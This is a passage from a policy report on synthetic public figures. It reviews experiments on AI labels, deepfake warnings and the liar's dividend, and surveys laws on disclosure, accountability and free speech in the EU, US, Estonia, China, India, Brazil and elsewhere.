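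Those experiments used only misleading images, so they could not show whether labels also hurt honest posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this by asking 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts. Half the claims were true, and half the images came from AI. Participants saw either no labels, correct labels, or a mixture of correct and mistaken ones.

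Participants tended to read the label as a sign that the claim was false. They rejected 84.9% of false claims with labelled AI images, compared with 82.1% without labels. But labelling also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Labels on other people's posts would therefore slightly help a campaign that illustrates false claims with real photographs.

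The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones:

sensitivity = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, and a sensitivity of 0 means that people cannot tell the difference. Sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The fall was tiny and only just statistically significant, but sensitivity would have risen if the labels had improved people's judgement.

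People also draw conclusions from a missing label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on the "implied truth effect", in which unlabelled items gained credibility because others carried warnings. This happened even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. The many AI-generated posts that platforms failed to label in Indicator's tests may therefore have looked more genuine than they would have on a platform with no labels.

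The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. A legislator who suspects that some of her mail is machine-written is in a similar position, though she has more reason to check the source than someone booking a holiday.

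### Labels on arguments

An AI label matters less when a message offers an argument instead of evidence that something happened. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it.

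*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result from 1,601 Americans who read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

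A reader can weigh an argument for paying athletes without knowing who wrote it, but the news value of a video of a minister resigning depends on whether she resigned. Labels therefore matter more on forged likenesses than on AI-written policy arguments.

Viewers may also misread a label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi, who linked distrust of AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done everything. A ministry whose officials write every word for an avatar would therefore benefit from saying so. The paper also describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to generated news images when the publisher said the purpose was to protect someone's privacy than when it said the purpose was to save money. The images still lowered trust compared with photographs. This result suggests that audiences may accept the Venezuelan reporters' protective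 avatars more readily than the labour-saving Victoria Shi.

### Fakes that influence people who know they are fake

A clear warning does not stop a fake video from influencing people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In two of them, Americans watched a fictional local official named John Carter admit to taking a bribe. In the third, Britons watched a vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

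The table shows the share of people in the second and third experiments who judged the speaker guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Carter, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Palmer, fake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Palmer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

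The groups that watched Carter had only 34 to 40 people each, so the 47.1% could easily be off by 17 points in either direction. But the first experiment produced a similar figure, 53.3%. In that experiment, a comparison group watched a version with noise covering the confession, and only 12% judged Carter guilty because of the video.

The fake video influenced some participants even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 people who had read the warning said they thought the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Participants who saw the fake after a warning also considered Carter less suitable for public office than the comparison group did.

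Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an important weakness in the design. Carter and the fake were both fictional, so some participants may have judged him as they would a character in a film. Viewers of a gangster film will call the gangster guilty without believing that a crime took place. The participants' written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but the experiments cannot rule it out. A voter deciding whether to re-elect a real official would have more reason to care whether the confession happened.

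Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern with much larger samples. In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, participants read about a hit-and-run. Most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced belief in his guilt, but people who saw the warning still believed in it more strongly than those who never saw the video.

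In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on a discredited accusation when they have no other explanation for what happened, and nobody in the story named another suspect. If so, a politician's office should say where he was at the time as well as calling the video fake.

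Results conflict on whether fact-checks repair the damage deepfakes do to politicians' reputations. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation, and a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced or even eliminated the damage. But PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks failed to repair politicians' reputations and general media literacy lessons had almost no effect. The clips in that research showed politicians departing sharply from their usual rhetoric, which made the deception easier to notice.

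### Uncertainty

A fake can also leave people unsure what to believe. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, the best-known early study of this effect, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a large representative sample of the British public BuzzFeed's synthetic video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. More people were uncertain about the video than believed it.

Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* reports that people who were uncertain also trusted news on social media less afterwards, even after accounting for their earlier trust. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because people were randomly assigned a video but not a feeling of uncertainty. Someone who is confused by one video may be more wary of social media in general. Lower trust may also be reasonable if much of the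 news on social media is unreliable.

Clark and Lewandowsky found firmer evidence that general warnings can make genuine footage less persuasive. Telling people that deepfakes exist lowered their average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, although it did not convince them that the real video was fake. The researchers recommend avoiding such warnings altogether. An election authority that warns voters not to trust what they see may help a candidate who was filmed taking a bribe.

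### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on camera can try to make audiences doubt the footage by calling it fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake the "liar's dividend".

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling real evidence fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians, two from each party. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the evidence fake, while others saw no response. In one version of the response the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another the politician accused opponents of a smear.

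Claiming that a story was fake raised support for the politician involved when the story was a written report. In the two experiments that also used video, the increase for written reports was 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. In the earlier experiment, from February 2021, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read the claim.

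Politicians shown in a scandal on video gained no significant support by claiming the footage was fake in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. People may find video harder to dismiss than text, but the denials also differed. Politicians accused in writing said the story was untrue, while those on video had to claim that someone had fabricated the footage, which is a more elaborate story to believe.

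Part of the support politicians gain by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation probably has little to do with AI. These claims worked at least as well as a simple denial, so some of the gain may come from denying the story in any form. The claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, and they generally left trust in the media unchanged. Some people may have believed the story and welcomed a reason to keep supporting the politician.

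Both video experiments predate today's video generators, so dismissing a real video as a deepfake may work better now. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large effect in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real video of one of two American politicians slurring their words. They told participants that the politician was allegedly drunk, then had them read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

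The dividend may be smaller than it looks because the experiment compared the deepfake claim with an apology. An apology for being drunk confirms the allegation, which saying nothing would not do. The researchers' own analysis also suggests a smaller dividend. The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points on average, but only 0.20 of that, about a sixth, came from people believing that someone had manipulated the video. The experiment shows that people will doubt a real video because a politician tells them to, but it is much weaker evidence that lying helps a politician more than saying nothing.

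In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and other political figures was AI-generated, although it was genuine. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it, while only two replies (1.9%) expressed belief. Many people pointed to overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes that they thought AI could not produce. That argument will become weaker as voice cloning improves.

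Mohamed also studied replies to a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, posted by an Israeli presenter in March 2024. Of 106 replies, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. But most of the sceptics attacked the presenter or his account of events, and only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. Some accepted the recording as real and defended what the general appeared to say. Popular replies on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and people who believed Ardol may have stayed quiet. The replies still suggest that a denial's success depends heavily on what people already think of the person making it.

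### Trust in officials who are openly artificial

Albanians know without a label that Diella is artificial, so it is more useful to ask whether they trust it less than a human official and whom they blame when it is wrong. There is little direct evidence on this. The closest findings come from experiments on public administration software that, unlike Diella, has no face and gives no speeches.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers. They considered it more legitimate when it supported people instead of replacing them, and they consistently rejected decisions that AI made alone. If Albanians feel the same way, a promise that Diella would help officials spot rigged tenders would have appealed to them more than Rama's promise that it would make every decision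 on tenders. The review also mentions a 2023 Finnish survey on AI in cities, in which respondents wanted AI to be functional rather than human-like.

Trust also depends on the task. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites Ingrams and colleagues, who found that citizens trusted human agents more than machines on tax matters.

Trust also depends on what people learn about the system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants read about government tasks that officials did either alone or with AI. When the description stressed the benefits of AI for routine work, trust in government rose moderately, but participants felt less in control. When it dealt with dependence on AI, or with whether people could assess and contest its decisions, trust fell below the level for human officials working alone. Advertising an AI system's speed at its launch may therefore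 win trust that disappears when a company loses a tender and cannot find out why.

The experiment on policy messages is probably the closest comparison for spokespeople, since it tested an AI expert against a human one and found no significant difference in persuasion. But the participants read arguments about policies such as paying athletes. They did not hear a government announce an evacuation and could not question a minister afterwards.

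These findings don't show whether people blame the human in charge less when a synthetic figure makes a mistake. Voters might excuse a minister because "the computer" got it wrong, or they might blame her more for using a computer at all. Surveys on replacing politicians with AI don't settle this, because they measure what people want before anything has gone wrong. Researchers could test it by presenting the same false announcement through a human spokesperson, an avatar reading approved text and a chatbot answering live, then asking people whether the minister should resign. They could also vary whether she had approved the words, since people may forgive her only if she had not.

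### Small average effects and close races

Experiments usually make people pay more attention than they would on their phones. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded participants who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, and Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen for at least five seconds. Someone scrolling through a feed may miss the label, the video or both. Labels therefore probably have less effect outside experiments, but many fakes probably do too. However, a voter may see the same fake ten times from people she trusts, which a single viewing in an experiment cannot reproduce.

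Field evidence is more realistic but rarely includes a comparison group. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The Week's *Believe it when AI see it* remarked that some voters "may have been surprised" to find her name on the ballot paper. Connolly won, but neither a win nor a defeat could prove whether the fake had affected the vote.

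A fake with a very small average effect could still decide a close race. Suppose 200,000 people vote, 10% of them see a fake, and 1% of those who see it switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up. That is 200 people, or 0.1% of voters. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 400 votes, which is enough to turn a 300-vote win into a 100-vote loss.

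Survey experiments of the usual size are too small to reliably detect a one-point change in an evenly divided race. To have an 80% chance of finding one, researchers would need about 39,000 people who saw the fake and as many who didn't. If an experiment with 2,000 participants finds no significant effect, the fake could still swing a close election.

Averages can also hide larger effects in small groups. *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* found that a fake tailored to a particular group did more damage in that group, though the group was smaller than the researchers had expected. A fake can also harm one official even if the public barely notices and opinion polls show no effect. If a fake confession persuades three of the five people who decide whether to reappoint a planning officer, she loses her job.

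None of this is evidence that such harm has happened. Rain, a leaflet or a local newspaper story could also decide a race that close, and a fake might win sympathy for its target. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* notes that there is already abundant literature speculating about what deepfakes could do. To show that a fake changed a result, investigators would need to estimate how many voters saw it and changed their vote because of it, then compare that number with the margin.

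Sometimes the winning margin alone makes it implausible that a fake changed an election's result. If 20,000 people saw the fake and the winner led by 10,000 votes, at least 5,000 of those people, or one in four, would have had to switch sides because of it.

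## Rules that keep an identifiable person answerable

Most new laws on synthetic public figures rely on labels, which change people's beliefs only slightly. Even a label that everybody notices does not give the public anyone to question. Other rules can give the public someone to question by limiting who may hold power and making officials answer for what a synthetic figure says.

### Who may hold power

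The basic safeguard for authorisation is that only natural persons may hold public office. Albania's constitution applies this rule to ministers, and Wyoming's "qualified elector" requirement applies it to candidates. Cases like Diella's also need a rule that a synthetic figure gains no power from its title, a principle Albania's Constitutional Court endorsed in 2026. A parliament could strengthen this principle by passing a law that a decision has no effect unless the official who holds the power made it. A company that had lost a tender could then ask a court to cancel the award if the authority could not identify that official.

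In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under the US hacking law a person does the "accessing" even when an AI agent carries it out. In a report in Techdirt's *9th circuit* archive, Mike Masnick wrote that the challenge is figuring out which person. If a ministry's software wrongly refuses a permit, the person responsible could be the official who runs the software, the minister who ordered it or the contractor who configured it.

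Neither rule would stop a proxy candidate such as Victor Miller, a natural person who promised to obey his chatbot if elected mayor of Cheyenne. A law could require such candidates to disclose who operates the system and publish its instructions. Banning the promise would be much harder to justify, because candidates are free to promise to follow a party or a poll of their constituents.

### Naming an official

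EU law already contains a version of a named-official rule, in the form of an exemption. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The organisation is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

For this exemption, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require a reviewer who knows the subject and checks the facts. Correcting the grammar or approving a text at a glance does not count. The public should be able to find out easily which person, company or office is responsible and how to contact them. If anyone uses AI to change the substance after the review, the exemption no longer applies. One of the Commission's examples is a public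 safety warning that an official approves before a civil protection agency sends it out. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

This would be a good model for a general duty, but an agency can easily avoid the exemption by labeling its text as AI-generated, which lets it publish the text without reviewing it or naming anyone. The exemption also covers only text, so a ministry whose officials write every word for a realistic avatar still has to label the video.

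Courts hold lawyers to a stricter standard. In 2024 Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the state's election deepfake law with an expert declaration that cited a nonexistent journal article. The expert had used ChatGPT. The judge threw out the declaration and held that Ellison had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what he filed, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented the law's challengers.

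A similar rule for synthetic figures would make one official answer for each figure, no matter who or what wrote its words. That official would need the power to correct the figure and switch it off. Otherwise a ministry could appoint a junior employee to take the blame for a system she cannot change. Britain's central government departments must already publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public, and these records include the role of the senior official responsible. The requirement does not cover an MP's own chatbot, such as Mark Sewards's.

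### Logs, audits and a way to reach a person

The responsible official needs a record of what the figure said. For an avatar that reads a script, the approved text and the finished video are enough. For a live copy, the log has to include every question and answer, the instructions, and the model version, because a change to either of the last two can change the answers. An auditor could use such a log to find out how many people besides James Chin had received PMX AI's suggestion that Malaysia consider paying Sabah in instalments. If software ranks bids, the log should also show what the official did with each ranking.

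The AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, and organisations using those systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements were to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, so it may cover a candidate's chatbot. The list does not mention public procurement, so software that did the job Edi Rama promised for Diella could be exempt from logging even in an EU country.

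Constituents' questions can reveal their illnesses, debts and political opinions, so a party that runs a copy of a politician should not be free to read the whole log. An audit office that reports to parliament would be a better custodian of the log than a firm chosen by the minister. The office could read a random sample of answers, ask the copy the same questions in different words, and publish how often the replies differed from the politician's recorded position.

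EU data protection law gives people a limited right to reach a human. Someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can usually ask a person to intervene and can contest the result. But the right belongs to individuals, so a company that lost a tender could not use it. It also covers only decisions, so it would not help a woman who missed a deadline because a ministry's chatbot gave her the wrong date.

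A broader right would let anyone ask the responsible office to confirm or correct an answer within, say, ten working days. If a politician's copy answered 10,000 questions a year and 2% of the answers led to such a request, the office would receive about four requests a week.

### Estonia's identities for AI agents

Estonia plans to make it possible to look up whom an AI agent is acting for. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed an advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes", official digital identities for agents that act for people, companies or organisations. Michal said it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights" (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026).

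The owner could restrict what the agent may do. For example, she could let it view her data but not submit anything, or let it prepare payments up to a fixed amount. Without such limits, people may have to let an AI assistant do anything online that they can do themselves.

The government has mostly described aims rather than a finished design, but such a system could work as follows. A woman registers her agent, links its code to her identity and lists what it is allowed to do. When the agent contacts an agency, it presents the code. The agency checks that the code is valid and covers the request, and both sides keep a record. Suppose the agent tries to submit an objection to a new rule on furnaces. If it has permission only to draft letters, the agency won't accept the objection unless she sends it herself. If it has permission to submit objections, the agency knows whose objection it is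 and can ask her about it, though it can't tell from the code whether she has read it.

A ministry could use the same method to publish the limits of a spokesperson's authority. A journalist talking to Zayed, the UAE's AI spokesperson, could then check whether it was allowed to state a position on a border dispute or only to repeat approved text.

The plan had no start date when Michal announced it, and Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* noted that he had not settled who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Naming an organisation as the principal helps only if people know who controls it, because a front such as the International Burke Institute might also be able to register an agent. A lobbyist whose software poses as a human constituent would not present a code.

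### Europe's disclosure rules

Most of Article 50 concerns attribution, but it only partly ensures it. Chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*.

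The Commission interprets "deep fake" to cover realistic people who could plausibly exist, so the term includes an invented citizen's face as well as a forged likeness of a minister. It can also cover an authorised copy, because the maker does not have to intend to deceive anyone. A video may qualify if part of its expected audience, such as children or older people, would think it was real. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so a hidden watermark or a signed record in the file is not enough.

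The rules can also apply to organisations outside the EU that expect people in the EU to see their deepfakes. Ukraine's foreign ministry makes videos of Victoria Shi for citizens abroad, many of whom live in Poland and Germany, so it would probably have to label the videos. It already tells people that she is artificial.

Article 50 would do much less about invented constituents. The Commission does not count private correspondence as published text, so an AI-written email to a legislator needs no label, though the same message on a public comment portal might. A company that commissions an advertisement without controlling how the agency uses AI has no labelling duty. By the same reasoning, an industry group that paid a contractor for thousands of letters could leave any labelling to the contractor.

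A label also does not distinguish a forgery from an authorised copy. If a minister's office and a forger each made a video of her and labelled it as the law requires, viewers would know that both were artificial, but not which one she had approved.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies practical steps for marking and labelling. The Commission finalised it on 10 June 2026, and signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. Several national authorities will enforce the rules and may interpret them differently.

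### Labelling in China, India and New York

China relies more on tracing. Since September 2025 it has required AI services to add labels that people can notice and to embed metadata that identifies the provider. Social platforms must look for the metadata and warn users when they find it. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep records for at least six months. In a country where people must register online accounts under their real names, these rules make it easier to find forgers, as well as dissidents who use AI presenters.

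India has required prominent labels on realistic synthetic pictures, video and sound since February 2026. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check their answers, so they share the work with the people who made the material. But platforms have only three hours to remove unlawful material after an order from a court or the government, which leaves them little time to object if an official wrongly calls a genuine recording fake.

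New York's rule is narrower and concerns advertisements for goods and services. Since June 2026, advertisers who knowingly use a synthetic performer have had to disclose it conspicuously, with a penalty of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for later ones. A company that used a synthetic nurse to sell heaters would have to disclose that she was artificial, but a lobby group that used her to attack a rule on heaters could argue that it was not selling anything. Even if the rule applied, the disclosure would not name the group's funders.

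### Protecting faces and voices

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to give people a right over realistic digital imitations of their bodies, faces and voices. They could demand the removal of imitations they had not agreed to, with an exception for satire and parody. A politician could use this right without proving that a fake had lost her votes. But she would have to know about the fake first, so the right would do little against private forgeries like the voicemails in Marco Rubio's voice. Nobody could bring a claim over an invented constituent, because it doesn't imitate a real person.

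Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic AI-generated images, sound and video from election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. This rule is simpler because officials do not have to decide whether a fake harms a candidate. It applies even when the candidate consents, so it removes authorised copies as well as forgeries when voters have most reason to ask questions.

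In 2024, Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigns, even when the imitated person agrees, and barred campaign chatbots from posing as the candidate. In March 2026, it banned AI chatbots from recommending, ranking or giving opinions on candidates, even if a user asks.

Weeks later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all still ranking candidates, according to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT listed Tarcisio de Freitas among the favourites, though he had ruled out running for president. Grok identified a fake photograph of the candidate Flavio Bolsonaro as real and gave a date for the meeting it appeared to show. The new rule set no specific penalties. A lawyer told AFP that the court could impose daily fines, but that companies could challenge the amounts.

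### Free-speech rulings in the United States

American states that restrict election deepfakes must also comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Several of the court challenges involve the same video, a parody campaign advertisement that the commentator Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed two laws on election deepfakes that September, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

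California's AB 2839 banned realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against Kohls and two other plaintiffs.

Judge John Mendez objected that the law punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one. A supporter could have posted an invented video of a candidate rescuing a child, for example. Because the law treated speech differently according to its subject and viewpoint, it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means of pursuing it.

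Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes put them at risk, but found the state's methods too broad. Politicians could already sue for defamation. The state could have banned only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or let only candidates who had suffered harm sue. Instead, anyone who received a banned video could sue, even over a repost. Mendez also found the law too vague, since a fake of a candidate calling for open borders might cost her some votes and win her others. The state's own lawyer would not take a position on whether Kohls's video was illegal.

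The ruling is less convincing on the power of counter-speech. Mendez relied on the plaintiffs' expert, who called Grok and X's crowdsourced Community Notes "scalable solutions". Seven months later, Grok wrongly identified the fake photograph in Brazil as real. Clark and Lewandowsky also found in experiments that a fake confession can still influence people who know it is fake. But this doesn't justify AB 2839, because California could still have passed one of the narrower laws that Mendez described.

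The other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, Mendez struck it down too, but under federal rules that protect online platforms, and declined to rule on free speech. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Kohls's lawyers filed their answer in March 2026 and still listed the case as open in August.

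In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down the state's election deepfake law for similar reasons. The law applied from February of each election year and covered anyone who recklessly shared a deceptive deepfake that risked harming a candidate or changing votes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes Judge Shanlyn Park's objection that the law punished a mere "risk" of harm, whereas defamation and fraud typically require actual harm. The state argued that teaching voters to spot fakes would cost more than a ban, but Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also noted the plaintiffs' argument that Hawaii already bans knowingly false reports that a candidate has withdrawn. Such a ban would suit a case like the fake bulletin about Ireland's Catherine Connolly.

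Minnesota's law, which is still in force, makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake without the depicted person's consent within 90 days of an election, if the sharer intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks the law can lose the office she has won. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law but did not decide whether it is constitutional.

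The court found that Kohls could not challenge Minnesota's election deepfake law because it did not cover his videos, which he had labeled as parody. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video without a label, could challenge the law, but she had waited 16 months to sue and had voted for it herself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the judges refusing to give the "guidance" on free speech that the plaintiffs' lawyer had asked for.

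The free-speech question now goes back to the district court, where the case is on hold for possible coordination with a separate challenge by Musk's company X. A judge has rejected X's claim that federal platform rules override the Minnesota law but has not ruled on its free-speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

Older laws have a mixed record against forged likenesses. In January 2024, robocalls using a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million. The following year, a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

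### Satire and anonymous speech

European and American law now treat satire differently. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a satirist must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This exception applies only if the satire is evident, and the normal labelling rules apply if the video also informs people. In the United States, Judge Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke".

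Kohls had labelled his own video, so a disclaimer does not always ruin a joke. The disclaimer California required was unusually intrusive because its text would have filled the whole screen in many videos. A small mark inside the picture would be a reasonable compromise where the law allows it, since a caption can easily be lost in a repost like Musk's.

Rules that reveal who is behind a message can also silence people who have good reason to stay anonymous. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature in the case of Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Under Article 50, such speakers can remain anonymous because a deepfake label does not have to name anyone. The Venezuelan reporters behind La Chama and El Pana could comply by disclosing that their presenters are artificial.

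The duty to name a principal should fall on people who hold or seek public power, and on those who pay for influence in bulk. American courts have generally been more tolerant of rules requiring campaigns to disclose their funders than of rules restricting what campaigns may say. A law requiring firms like CiviClick to name the client behind 20,000 emails would probably survive a court challenge more easily than a law requiring labels on jokes. It would not apply to individual residents who write anonymously.

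### Checking consultations and meeting constituents

To protect responsiveness, a law could require agencies to check that the messages they receive came from the people named as senders. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended letting people ask for the removal of comments submitted falsely in their names, but this helps only people who find out about the comments.

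A stronger rule would require the agency to contact a random sample of senders by post or telephone whenever a consultation attracted, say, ten times the usual number of comments, and to publish the results before making its decision. If three of the five people who replied denied writing, a board would know in time to postpone its vote. The agency should not discard comments from people who fail to reply, or a lobbyist could get genuine objections thrown out by mixing them with fakes.

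Elected members could also have a duty to meet constituents. British MPs usually hold regular meetings called surgeries, but no law requires them to. An MP who spent four hours a week on ten-minute appointments could see 24 people, or about 1,100 in a 46-week year. That is under 2% of 70,000 constituents, so she would still need letters and perhaps a chatbot. But at the meetings she would hear opinions from real constituents rather than ones invented by a language model, and they could find out whether she agrees with her AI copy.

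Such a duty would put members at risk of attack. A man murdered the MP David Amess at a constituency surgery in 2021, and another killed Jo Cox on her way to one in 2016. Members would need security and the option of meeting people by appointment or by video. Constituents who work long hours or cannot travel would need those options too.

### How the safeguards apply to different figures

| Safeguard | Official avatar | Improvising copy | Proxy candidate | Fake constituent |
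|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people hold office | Keeps legal power with officials | Little effect, since the politician already holds office | The human qualifies and can still obey the software | No effect |
| Named person who must answer | Works well if that person controls the script | Gives people someone to blame after a mistake | Voters know the human but perhaps not the system's operator | The sponsor stays hidden |
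| Logs and independent audit | Show who approved each statement | Reveal repeated errors | Show whether the human followed the system | No effect |
| AI label | Discloses that the figure is artificial, but not who approved it | Does not show whether the politician holds the view | Covers the chatbot, not the human's promise | A dishonest sponsor leaves it out |
| Registered agent identity | Could list what the avatar may do | Could list subjects it may discuss | Could name the operator | Software posing as a person avoids it |
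| Likeness right | Protects the person whose face it uses | Little effect if the politician consented | Little effect | No real person can complain |
| Checking a sample of senders | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Can expose a large campaign |
| Meetings in person | Work if a responsible official attends | Let people check the copy's answers | Let voters question the human | Give the legislator evidence from real residents |

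Most of these safeguards depend on whoever runs the figure cooperating, so they do little about fake constituents. Checking senders and meeting residents work better because the official can do both without finding the sponsor.

### When the government runs the figure

The AI Act's definition of a deployer includes public authorities, so a ministry in the EU has to label its deepfakes just as a company does. But each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A regulator may also hesitate to investigate the government that sets its budget, and a fine paid to the treasury only transfers money from one part of the state to another.

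An order to correct or withdraw the figure would be more useful, but someone outside the government must be able to request one. In Albania, 39 opposition deputies could not get a ruling on whether Diella's title was constitutional. A law could let a minority of legislators, an ombudsman or the national audit office bring such a case without first proving that the figure had harmed them.

The enforcer also needs enough independence to act against powerful politicians. Brazil's electoral court did so when it barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from running for office over false claims about the voting system. A body with that much power could also suppress legitimate criticism. Park raised a similar concern in Hawaii, where officials' own biases could have determined which deepfakes they punished.

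Duties that apply only to the government's own figures largely avoid this problem. Requiring a ministry to publish its avatar's scripts, the name of the office that approved them and any later corrections does not restrict a citizen's free speech. Journalists and opposition parties could then check what the avatar said without waiting for a regulator to act.
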